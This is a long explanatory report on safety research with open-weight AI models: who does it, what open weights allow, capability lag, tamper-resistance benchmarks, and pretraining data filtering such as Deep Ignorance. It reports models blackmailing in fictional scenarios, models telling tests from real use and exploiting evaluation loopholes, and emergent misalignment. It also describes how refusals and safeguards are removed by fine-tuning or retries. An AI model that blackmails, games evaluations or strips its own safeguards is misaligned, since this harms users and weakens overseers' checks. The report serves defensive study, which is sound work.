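# Safety research on open AI models: who does it, who pays for it, and whether it keeps pace

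## What are open models, and what does safety research on them involve?

An open model is an AI model that its developer publishes for anyone to download. At a minimum, the developer publishes the weights, which are the billions of numbers the model learns in training and uses to turn an input into an answer. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own machines, study its internal workings, train it further and share it. Closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, stay on their makers' servers, and outsiders can only send them requests. Safety research on open models aims to find out what harm they could do or help people do, and to make that harm less likely.

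### Open weights and open source

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, whether or not its training data and code are public. An open-source model also comes with the training code and the information about its data that a person would need to study or rebuild it. People often call all open models "open source", which is wrong for most of them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, points out that most leading releases include the weights but not the datasets or the training pipeline.

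Open models are usually judged against the Open Source AI Definition, issued in 2024 by the Open Source Initiative, which also maintains the standard definition of open-source software. To meet it, a developer must release the model's parameters and the code for preparing data and training. The developer can keep some of the data private, but must describe the data in enough detail "so that a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system" (quoted in BigDATAwire, 2024). According to the Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, the requirements depend on the data's legal status: developers must share data that the law lets them reshare, say where to find data that others can inspect or buy, and describe in detail data that nobody may pass on, such as patient records. Some critics want all the data released, arguing that anything less weakens reproducibility and security.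 The Initiative replies that such a rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche.

Few prominent models meet even the weaker standard. Mozilla (2026), in *The State of Open Source AI*, checked sixteen notable open releases in August and found that none supplied the required data information. Mozilla is not neutral, since it endorsed the definition in 2024, according to Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data*. It also prints the result next to the ten points of the Open Source Initiative's older software definition, which contain no rule about training data, so the finding is best read as being about data alone. When the Initiative had volunteers try out its AI definition, however, Pythia, from the non-profit EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, both passed, while Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed.

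Many models fall between the two kinds. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of NVIDIA, which publishes much, but not all, of the data behind its Nemotron models. Licences also vary. Most of Alibaba's Qwen models have a licence that allows almost any use, whereas Moonshot AI requires a separate agreement from large hosting businesses that offer its Kimi K3. Meta's licences forbid certain uses, but they don't stop someone who is willing to break them.

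### Who makes, hosts and studies them

"The open-model community" is a loose name for groups that have little in common beyond sharing files. Companies make nearly all the strongest models. The main companies are Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai in China, and Meta, NVIDIA, Amazon and France's Mistral elsewhere. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, followed about 1,500 main open models and found that Chinese ones overtook American ones in the summer of 2025. Mozilla counted eight open-weight models, seven of them Chinese, among the ten most used in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. Most of the US open models above 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones, according to the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) in its account of a Hugging Face survey, *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*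 (2026).

The non-profits EleutherAI and Ai2 build models largely so that researchers can study them, and they publish the data and code too. A few public bodies do the same. A Swiss consortium, for example, trained a national model on public supercomputers and released everything. Open models of all kinds account for about a third of real-world AI use, by Mozilla's estimate, but only 4% of the revenue.

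The company Hugging Face runs the site that hosts most of these models. Its latest survey, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026), came out on 30 November. It counted more than three million public models, according to *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng). The great majority are derivative models or small experiments uploaded by individuals and small teams. A derivative model is a modified version of somebody else's release, such as one compressed to fit a laptop. Alibaba's Qwen family alone has more than 170,000 derivatives. Hugging Face (2026) found that models from independent developers rose from 17% of downloads before 2022 to 39% in 2025.

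Nobody could test three million models, and testing only the most popular ones could miss dangerous ones. Wallstreetcn reports that 1.5% of the repositories, or about 44,000, receive 99.2% of the downloads. But where the size is known, models with fewer than one billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads, and models above 100 billion, which include the most capable, account for 1%. A modified copy with no working safeguards could also do damage without becoming popular.

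The people who study open models also vary, from government institutes to individuals. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3 together on a set of hacking problems from Carnegie Mellon University, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Academics rely heavily on open weights. At the latest editions of three leading machine-learning conferences, papers that used only open-weight models outnumbered papers that used only closed ones by three to one, Ifeng reports. *How far behind are open models* (2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, lists who ran each of its 17 benchmarks, or standard tests. The list includes research organisations such as METR and Epoch AI, and one benchmark is under a single person's name. Those tests mostly measure ability, and only some of the people who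 run them also work on safety.

### The kinds of work

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can do a harmful thing. One AISI test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines that an attacker must work through in 32 steps. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), testers gave each model up to 100 million tokens (fragments of words) per run, usually over ten runs, and counted the steps it completed. The network has no active defenders, so a good score is weaker evidence that a model could break into a well-guarded firm.

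Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model fail or cause harm, in order to find its weaknesses. For example, in the same AISI tests, DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past the refusal by trying again a few times.

Other researchers build safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from helping people cause harm. A developer might train a model to decline questions about making a pathogen more infectious, or remove material on that subject from the training data. Testing and safeguards influence each other. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices build biological weapons.

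Alignment research tries to make a model pursue the aims that its developers and users intend. Interpretability research studies a model's internal calculations to work out how it arrives at its answers. In a simple experiment, a researcher records those calculations while the model gives true and false answers, then looks for a pattern that distinguishes the true answers from the false ones. Tse and colleagues note that some of this research can't be done through a company's API because it requires access to the model's parameters.

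All of this work depends on routine upkeep, such as maintaining test software, sorting reports of flaws, moderating uploads and writing documentation. For example, testers who want to keep their questions secret often rent an open model from an independent hosting company instead of its developer, but *How far behind are open models* warns that bugs at these hosts can lower a model's scores without anyone noticing. Someone has to compare hosts, find the fault and rerun the test, or a dangerous model may look weaker than it is.

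### What changes once the weights are out

The most basic difference between safety research on open and closed models is that a company can open a closed model later but cannot take back an open release. When testers find a serious flaw in a closed model, the maker can repair or withdraw it for every user at once, whereas a repaired open-weight model protects only the people who choose to install it. Tests before release therefore matter more for open-weight models, but those tests have become harder to trust. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

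Safeguards can also be removed. Changing a released model's weights or internal states so that its safeguards fail is usually called tampering. AISI describes refusal training as often easy to reverse for anyone with the weights. Further training on harmless, ordinary data also sometimes weakens safeguards by accident. The largest models take a lot of computing power and skill to run and retrain, so Tse and colleagues expect mainly well-resourced actors to misuse them. But one such actor can upload the altered model, and others can then use it without needing the skill to alter it themselves.

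Finally, the developer of an open model cannot see how people use it on their own machines. Companies with closed models can watch for signs of abuse, filter answers and ban users, but developers cannot do this for copies running on private machines. Researchers also have no central records of misuse to learn from, so they have to estimate the danger largely from tests.

People who accept all this still disagree about what to do. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) concedes that open weights have no "kill switch" but argues that a US ban would make matters worse by leaving the field to Chinese developers. Tse and colleagues leave loss of human control out of their list of risks because, they say, there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Z.ai, which co-wrote the list, releases open-weight models.

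### How far open models trail closed ones

Capability lag is the time an open model takes to match what the best closed model could do. It serves as a warning period for safety, because a dangerous skill that first appears in a closed model will probably appear some months later in a model that anyone can download and alter. Researchers measure the lag by taking an open model's score and finding the date when closed models were at that level. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) did this on 3 December with a general index of ability. Epoch AI averaged the daily lag from January to late May 2026.

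| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, as Ifeng reports it (November 2026) | AI World's composite leaderboard | 2 to 5 months |
| Raschka (December 2026) | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | about 3 months for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 6 for Amazon's Ergo |
| Epoch AI (May 2026) | An index built from many benchmarks | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla (September 2026) | The length of task a model can complete | about 4.4 months |
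| AISI (July 2026) | Hacking tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models* (2026) | 9 public and 8 private benchmarks | 4 to 6 months on public ones, 8 to 10 on private ones |

The estimates disagree more than they appear to. Epoch AI counts an open model as level with an older closed one unless the closed one is better by a statistically clear margin. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the estimated lag rises from four months to six. The difference between public and private tests is larger. Open models lag further behind on private questions, which suggests that some of their developers train towards the public ones. Degraded hosting may account for part of this difference. Closed companies also keep some of their best models unreleased, which would make the true lag longer still.

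It is also unclear whether the lag is shrinking or growing. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking skills through most of 2025, and open models have since gained ground. *How far behind are open models* finds that the overall gap has grown since January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. The evidence supports little more than a rough estimate that the warning period is between two and ten months, depending on the skill and the test.

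### What keeping pace would require

Safety research keeps pace if researchers repeatedly produce adequate work soon enough and have lasting support. A test is adequate only if it would find a dangerous ability if the model had it, including after someone has removed the safeguards.

Whether a safety evaluation comes soon enough depends on the testing lag, the time between a model's release and the first substantial safety evaluation by someone other than the developer. Hugging Face puts the average period of active interest in an open model at about six weeks, so a careful evaluation that takes three months will reach most users after they have chosen a model. It could still inform defenders and the developer's next release.

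Safety research on open models has to be repeated because the models keep changing. According to Lambert's timeline, Z.ai released GLM-5 in February 2026, GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August. Results for one version do not establish whether the next is safe. Funding therefore has to last, because a grant for one evaluation of GLM-5 does not pay anyone to test GLM-5.3.

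## What safety research do open weights let outsiders do?

Outsiders can use a closed model's paid interface, or API, to test whether the model refuses a dangerous request or how well it solves a hacking problem. They can't see how it reached its answer, and they can change very little about the model.

*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) compared 258 papers that needed a model's weights with 137 that used closed models. Nearly all the closed-model papers only sent prompts. Just eight retrained the model, and the team had to search for those separately. Of the papers that needed weights, 67% trained the model further and 27% examined its internals. The sample favours well-cited papers that name a model in the title or abstract, so these percentages are only a rough guide to the whole field.

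### What a researcher can do with the weights

A language model passes text through layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers into another. Researchers call these numbers activations, and anyone who runs the model on their own machine can record all of them. But if a pattern in the activations appears whenever the model refuses a request, that does not prove the pattern causes the refusal.

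To test that, the researcher changes the activations. In one common method, they run the model on a harmful request and on a similar harmless one. They then repeat the harmless run, but replace the activations at one layer with those from the harmful run. If the model now refuses the harmless request, that layer carries at least part of what triggers refusal. Repeating this layer by layer narrows down where in the model refusal is triggered.

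Researchers can also edit a model's layers. Miller and colleagues describe a team in Singapore that identified several "critical safety layers" in Llama 2 and Mistral models and edited them. The edited models better resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, and still answered ordinary questions. Another team found that small edits to a single layer could make a model give bad answers about biotechnology and finance.

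Open weights also give researchers full control over fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Some companies sell fine-tuning for their closed models, but with tight limits. When Miller and colleagues examined OpenAI's service, customers could upload a file of up to 512 megabytes and adjust a handful of settings. The service reported the model's error on both the training examples and examples held back for checking, and its accuracy at predicting the next token. Customers could not see what had changed inside the model or use their own training method.

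Outsiders can also compare checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training, to find out when a behaviour first appears and what else changes at the same time. This work depends on which checkpoints the developer releases, and many developers of open-weight models publish only the finished model, sometimes with the version from before chat training.

A downloaded model stays the same, so another team can repeat an experiment on it years later, whereas companies change and retire their closed models. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, checked 74,029 papers on language technology, most of them not about safety. Of the 20,575 that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 34.3% relied on at least one that its maker had shut down by June 2026. For 1,348 papers, every such model had been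 shut down. Only 14% of mentions of closed models gave the exact version. Having the weights does not guarantee an identical result, because the second team also needs the same code, prompts and settings, and small differences in how machines do the arithmetic can change an answer.

### What also needs the training data

A model's weights contain what it learned but no record of where it learned it. If a tester finds that a model can explain how to make a nerve agent, they can't tell from the weights which documents it learned this from, or whether removing them before training would have helped. Researchers also need the training data to check whether a model has memorised private text or was trained on the questions in a test. To connect a change in behaviour to particular documents, they need to know the order in which the model was trained on them.

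Few popular open models allow research that requires their training data, because their developers rarely publish it. Experiments that change the data require training a model from scratch. *Deep Ignorance*, for example, removed hazardous text from the data before training.

### EleutherAI and Pythia

EleutherAI made the best-known models for studying training, but it began as an effort to reproduce OpenAI's GPT-3 in the open. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded it in July 2020 as a group on the chat platform Discord. Most early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields, according to *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022). They wanted the public to be able to study such a model, including its dangers. They assembled the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of text, and trained a series of models leading up to GPT-NeoX-20B, which in early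 2022 was for a time the largest open-source language model.

EleutherAI's *The past and future of AI alignment at Eleuther* describes how alignment grew from the subject of a single discussion channel into reading groups, and then became the main concern of much of the leadership. The founders left to work on alignment full time at OpenAI and at Conjecture, a new company.

By then other organisations were releasing large models too, so EleutherAI no longer had to train its own models to study. It had also reached the limits of volunteer work. Phang and colleagues report that volunteers, many of whom had full-time jobs elsewhere, drifted away from projects or delivered their work late. In early 2023 the group became a research institute, and more than twenty regular contributors could work on research full time. EleutherAI now has 15 full- and part-time staff and a dozen or so regular volunteers.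 Its safety work covers safeguards for open-weight models and failures such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

The Pythia models came out in April 2023, soon after this change. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, once on the Pile and once on a copy with near-duplicate texts removed. For each version of the data, all eight models trained on the same text in the same order. The team published 154 checkpoints for each of the 16 models, saved more often during the first thousand steps, and a tool that reconstructs the training data used at each step.

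This setup allowed experiments that were impossible with finished weights alone. Biderman and colleagues went back to late checkpoints and repeated the last 7% or 21% of training with most masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. The retrained models scored lower on a test of gender bias, very likely because of the pronouns, since everything else in training was the same. The team also found that a passage's position in the training data made no difference to whether the model memorised it, which suggests that a developer can't protect private text by placing it early. Finally, they found that models with at least 2.8 billion parameters did better on tasks involving terms that were common in their training data. This link appeared about 45% of the way through training and was largely absent in smaller models.

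Pythia is now old and weak compared with current models, and several projects have taken over parts of its role. *PolyPythias* (2025) trained each model size it covered nine more times, starting from different random numbers, and added about 7,000 checkpoints, which researchers can use to check whether a finding is an accident of one training run. Ai2's Olmo 3 is much stronger than Pythia. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), its 32-billion-parameter base model outperformed the other fully open models of that size and came within a few points of strong open-weight models in mathematics and coding.

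Developers released more models with records of their training in 2026. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model from the chipmaker AMD with checkpoints from every major stage of training. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes the latest version of the Swiss national model, which comes with the code and data needed to retrace its development. *SwaFlow* (2026) presents a less common type of language model, with 386 saved training states and the exact order of the training data.

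For some purposes, though, nothing has replaced Pythia. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) studies how a model learns to turn its internal numbers into words. This learning begins early in training, so the study needed many checkpoints from around step 1,000. Olmo 3 has none between the start of training and step 1,000, and Hugging Face's SmolLM3 has one only every 40,000 steps. The study used Pythia as its main subject and Ai2's older OLMo 2 as a check.

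### What recent studies have found

Emergent misalignment is one of the main topics of recent work on open weights. It occurs when training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it also behave badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers first reported it in early 2025, mostly in GPT-4o, a closed model that they fine-tuned through OpenAI's paid service. They could discover the effect without open weights, but outsiders need open weights to look inside a model for the cause.

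*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) looks for a common mechanism in three models, one trained narrowly on medicine, one on finance and one on sport. It first confirms that all three misbehave outside those subjects. Each model gave eight answers to each of 168 unrelated prompts. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the finance model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%.

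The study then took fixed pairs of answers, one good and one bad, and calculated how likely each model was to produce them. Compared with the original model, all three had shifted towards the bad answer in nine of the ten pairs set aside for checking. The medical model had written the bad answers, so its shift is less surprising than those of the finance and sports models. The result would fit a shared cause, but ten pairs are few, and different mechanisms could produce the same preference. Few closed models could be measured this way, because their interfaces seldom report how likely the model is to give an answer the researcher supplies.

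*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that a model's activations on test questions before harmful training could predict, to some extent, how well aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. If this proves reliable, a developer might be able to find a model's weak points before anyone fine-tunes it. The study also tested whether changing the training schedule could produce a model that learned the narrow task equally well without becoming broadly misaligned, but found no strong example.

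*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the effect appears across model families, sizes and training methods. Even a rank-1 adapter, about the smallest trainable add-on to a model, can cause it. Researchers have not agreed on an explanation. The paper also warns that researchers who test only the fine-tuned model may blame the new training for faults the model already had. Its benchmark measures eight kinds of bad behaviour before and after fine-tuning and compares the results with those from a copy trained on harmless data. These comparisons are easy with open weights because the original model remains available.

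Open weights also let outsiders study models close to the frontier. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) says that the release of DeepSeek R1 made independent safety research on such models possible, citing work by the interpretability company Goodfire. R1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and outsiders could study both that text and the activations behind it. OpenAI's o1, the leading closed model of that kind at the time, hid its full reasoning from users.

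### How much safety research uses open models

*Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?*, an analysis on LessWrong, examines which models were used in papers from 2019 to 2025 that appeared in annual reviews of technical safety research. Of the 330 papers that used identifiable models, 25.8% used only open models and 64.2% used both open and closed ones, so nine in ten used an open model. Among the 93 most-cited papers, 12.9% used only open models and 72.0% used both.

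These figures overstate how much safety research depends on weights, because some of the papers only sent prompts to the open models. They are still evidence that outsiders can do a lot of research without the best closed models. Of the 477 papers and posts scored in the same analysis, only 13 (2.7%) had a main result that required a frontier model, meaning one among the most capable of its time. In interpretability, 86.5% of the work needed only weaker models or none at all. Capability mattered more in evaluation, where 62.5% of the work could show its main result with weaker models but was materially stronger with more capable ones.

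An AI model assigned the scores. When the analyst scored ten papers by hand, only five of the scores matched the model's, though none of the disagreements involved the frontier category. The data also leaves out unpublished research inside AI companies, which probably depends most on frontier models.

### Hardware, model size and transfer to closed models

Some of the best open models are too large for most researchers to run. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes, which fits on one good graphics processor. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters, and even at one byte per parameter it needs more memory than eight 80-gigabyte processors have combined. Retraining all of a model's weights by standard methods takes roughly 16 bytes per parameter, about eight times as much memory as running it at two bytes per parameter.

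Researchers therefore mostly use small models. Dong and colleagues found that the median open-weight model in the papers they studied had 8 billion parameters. Use of models above 70 billion parameters was also more concentrated in a few institutions. On a scale from zero (all institutions use them equally) to one (a single institution accounts for all use), concentration in 2026 was 0.90 for these models and about 0.82 for models of up to 10 billion.

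Researchers can still do serious work with small models. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studied how parts of a model specialise during training, running Pythia models on either a Mac laptop or a single NVIDIA server. But publishing the data doesn't remove the hardware problem. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) notes that most research groups could not afford to retrain the larger OLMo models from scratch, even with all the necessary materials.

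Whether a small model is good enough depends on the research question. Emergent misalignment appears at many sizes, so many experiments on it can use a small model. Pythia's smaller models largely lacked the link between term frequency and accuracy, and a researcher who had only those models might have concluded that the link didn't exist. The problem is worse for research on controlling models that might work against their users. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* points out that such controls are hard to test on a model too weak to subvert them.

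Findings from open models may also not apply to closed ones, which have different training data and safeguards. Some behaviours do appear in both. In *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study that placed models in fictional company scenarios, several closed models resorted to blackmail, as did the open-weight DeepSeek R1 in 79% of the main trials. Methods probably transfer better than measurements. The rate of bad behaviour in Llama is weak evidence of the rate in Claude, but Anthropic can test a technique developed on Llama on its own models. *International AI Safety Report 2025* finds that closed developers frequently adopt techniques and safety practices from open-weight models. However, outsiders can't check whether a mechanism they found in an open model also exists in a closed one.

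Sharing hardware partly addresses the cost of large models. The National Deep Inference Fabric, based at Northeastern University in the United States, keeps large open models running, and researchers send it short programs as well as prompts. A program might record or replace the activations at one layer and return the result. This lets a group with little equipment examine a model it could not run itself. But users can study only the models the facility hosts, and they cannot each retrain all the weights of a shared copy. Closed companies could offer similar access to their own models, but Miller and colleagues think these companies have good commercial reasons not to, since it might expose their trade secrets.

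### Do open releases subsidise safety research?

Companies that release weights give safety researchers models they could not afford to train. In this way, companies trying to make models more powerful seem to subsidise safety research, especially in interpretability. Much interpretability research would be impossible without weights. It is the largest safety topic at the main machine-learning conferences, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers accepted since 2019, according to *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*

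But open weights also help people who aren't working on safety. In the sample that Miller and colleagues studied, many papers used open weights to make models more capable, cheaper or faster. For example, university researchers modified GPT-2 in 2022 so that it needed less memory to handle long texts, and at least seven other papers in the sample used their method. The method makes safety experiments cheaper, but it also makes it cheaper to train a more powerful model. NVIDIA researchers shrank an open Mistral model from 12 billion parameters to 8 billion, and the smaller model outperformed others of similar size.

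Safety is also a small part of the research that could benefit from open weights. In the same conference count, it made up 8.3% of the papers accepted at two leading conferences in 2026, up from 0.3% in 2019. Open releases may have contributed to that growth, but so may new funding and greater public concern about AI. The figures are approximate because an AI model sorted the papers by title and abstract.

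If open weights sped up all research equally, there would be more safety research, but it would not catch up with capabilities research. Open weights may help safety research more, because outside safety researchers depend on them more than the leading capability developers do. OpenAI and Anthropic can experiment on their own models, whereas a university interpretability group may have only open models. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Mapping technical safety research at AI companies* thought that outside research had probably done more than the companies' own to advance safety relative to capabilities, and that open weights had probably been good "so far". That comment predates the stronger open models of 2025 and 2026.

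The advantage is smaller when other developers are included. American companies that adapt Chinese open models, for example, avoid much of the work of building their own. Settling the question would require an estimate of how much slower each kind of research would have been without the releases, which counts of published papers can't provide.

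## Can the community build safeguards that last after release?

Refusal training is easy to reverse partly because it happens after the model has learned the hazardous material. Some researchers try to make safeguards added at this stage harder to remove. Others try to keep the model from learning the material in the first place, which has so far worked much better, though not well enough to stop a determined attacker.

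### Tamper-resistant training and unlearning

Tamper-resistant training is meant to prepare a model for attack. In one method, TAR, the developer repeatedly trains the model towards harmful behaviour, as an attacker would, measures how harmful it becomes, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. Another method, SEAM, aims to make harmful training backfire instead of resisting it. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested both methods and found them vulnerable to simple attacks.

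Unlearning is meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. Typically, the developer trains the model to do badly on hazardous text while maintaining its performance on ordinary text. But training this late seems to hide knowledge more than erase it, so a little further training can bring it back.

Casper and colleagues compared researchers' claims about their own defences with the results of outside attacks. Researchers often report that a defence withstands training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. In outside tests, the best defences have held for only several hundred training steps, each of which updates the weights once. The comparison is rough because one step usually covers several examples. Defences that last longer tend to leave the model less knowledgeable and less fluent.

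Weak tests explain part of the gap. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) put 21 open-weight models through nine kinds of tampering and tried 40 settings of each attack to find the most damaging one. It scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant, specific and convincing answers. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test, since a model that has lost most of its abilities is little use to an attacker.

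All 21 models scored above 0.74 under the worst attack, including five that other researchers had specially hardened. TAR did best of the five, lowering the worst score by 0.12, but it also greatly reduced the model's score on the knowledge test. Even before any attack, the TAR model scored about 0.18, against 0.45 for the same model without the defence.

The team also tried defences against a deliberately weak attack, with little training and little harmful data. A defence called Booster cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Under a full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82. A developer who had run only the weak test would have thought the defence worked.

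Most of these models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but two larger ones, with 32 and 70 billion, were about as easy to tamper with. *TamperBench* measures whether refusals last, but it did not test models that lack the hazardous knowledge altogether.

### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch with and without text related to biological weapons, then tried to teach the missing knowledge to the models that had not seen it. The project, a collaboration between EleutherAI and AISI, is the strongest example so far of safety engineering led by the open-model community.

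They measured that knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public test of about 1,270 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology and the genetic modification of viruses. The questions cover knowledge that someone building a weapon would need, but nothing dangerous in itself, so the team could publish its data, filters and models.

The filter has two stages, so that only a small share of documents goes through the second, which takes more compute. The first stage checks each document against a list of 6,178 specialist terms, which a language model drew from about 15,000 relevant scientific papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, go straight into the training data. The rest are flagged for the second stage, a classifier that determines which to remove. This is a small model that the team trained on about 198,000 labelled documents to recognise hazardous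 biology. On test sets, the list of terms caught 98% of the relevant documents, but roughly half of what it flagged was harmless.

Filtering more than 400 million documents took about a day and a half on 80 NVIDIA H100 processors. Building and running the full two-stage filter used 0.83% as much computation as training one model.

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, used the same design as one of the Pythia models, and trained on 550 billion tokens of text. The first model trained on unfiltered text. For the second model, the "strong filter" removed every document that the list of terms flagged, 8% to 9% of the total. For the third, the "weak filter" did the same during the first 500 billion tokens but used the classifier for the last 50 billion, where it removed about 5% of the documents. The team kept the rest of the training the same, so any large difference between the models should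 come from the filtering.

WMDP-Bio is easy to game. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Three language models each got at least half the questions right from the answer options alone. The team therefore dropped the 405 questions that all three had answered correctly this way. They also ran a version of the test that never shows the model the options together, and checked which answer the model assigned the highest probability.

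| Model | Hazardous biology, guessable questions removed | Hazardous biology, options not shown together | General ability, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.0% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

On the second version, both filtered models did about as well as random guessing. On the multiple-choice version they stayed some way above that, perhaps because the options still contained clues. General ability hardly changed. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one reading test, so it is not good evidence that filtering improves a model. The strong filter lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, by 1.7 percentage points.

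EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a plainer account of the same project, says the team was surprised by how little harm it did to remove so much innocent text. They concluded that developers should worry more about removing too little than too much.

### How much tampering the filtered models withstood

The team then trained the models further on about 300 million tokens of biology papers, over 10,000 steps. This was a demanding test because the papers included those the exam questions were based on. All the models improved, but the filtered ones still scored noticeably lower than the unfiltered model had before the attack.

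The team also tried circuit breaking, a safeguard applied late in training that teaches a model to scramble its activations when it processes hazardous material. A small amount of further training returned the model to the unfiltered model's level. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles was enough to undo the safeguard, whereas the filtered models learned no hazardous biology from those articles.

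Ten thousand steps is many times more than earlier defences had withstood, but Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such attack would cost less than $100 in rented computing. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) accept, in the ICLR 2026 version of their paper, that anyone who can run a hundred steps can almost certainly run thousands. EleutherAI claims only that filtered models resist tampering, and does not expect them to withstand unlimited training on good data.

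The case for filtering therefore rests on data being harder to get than computing power. WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues think truly dangerous material would be even harder to assemble. They also say nobody knows how much effort an attacker would need to build a dataset that works. If others can download the retrained model, only the first attacker has to obtain the data.

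This protection largely disappears when the filtered-out data is public. Maiwald and colleagues, from AISI, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, Oxford and elsewhere, tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Developers usually release such models with open weights, and someone could misuse them to help design a pathogen. The team trained models of up to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. The filtered models were clearly worse at predicting viral proteins and about as good on others. But further training on the missing sequences, most of which are in public databases, restored nearly all of the lost ability for less than $80, even in the largest model.

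### What filtering cannot do

A model that never learned a fact can still use it if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models did little better than chance without the summary, but came close to the unfiltered model when they had it. A search tool could supply the same information, and most current AI agents have one.

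Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the summaries, but only until someone trained it further. None of the team's defences withstood further training combined with supplied information.

How much this matters depends on what the model adds to the search. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could find the same papers with a search engine. But a model might explain or combine papers that a novice could not follow. Casper and colleagues suspect that a model ignorant of biology would also search less well, as human novices do, but they knew of no direct test of this in large models.

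Filtering also seems to suit some dangers better than others. It works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but it has not worked reliably for general tendencies, such as writing abusive text or going along with harmful requests, which a model can show without special knowledge. Hacking may be the hardest case, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A filter that removed it could leave a model less able to find and fix security flaws.

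### Why filtering did not seem to work for gpt-oss

OpenAI got a less encouraging result with gpt-oss, its open-weight model of August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company filtered the training data for hazardous material and cut several biology datasets by about half. The team compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed o4-mini, which does about as well on general tests but did not have the same cut in biology data. They trained both models not to refuse, then tested them on biology. If the cut had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse, but it did about as well as its general ability would predict.

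The simplest explanation is that important facts appear in many papers, so a model that reads half of them can still learn most of the facts. The comparison was also looser than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, because gpt-oss and o4-mini are different models, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how gpt-oss would have scored with the full data. Casper and colleagues conclude that how well filtering works may depend heavily on how a developer does it, but they could not compare the cases precisely because developers rarely publish how much they removed.

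Wallace and colleagues say that filtering brought no "easy wins". They also see a possible benefit, because if halving the biology data made so little difference, an attacker might not gain much by adding more. The result is stronger evidence against mild filtering than against the thorough filtering that O'Brien and colleagues tested.

Model size could also matter, because larger models can learn from fewer examples. The larger version of gpt-oss has about 120 billion parameters. If a few missed documents are enough to teach a large model, filters would have to become stricter as models grow.

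### Larger models and newer methods

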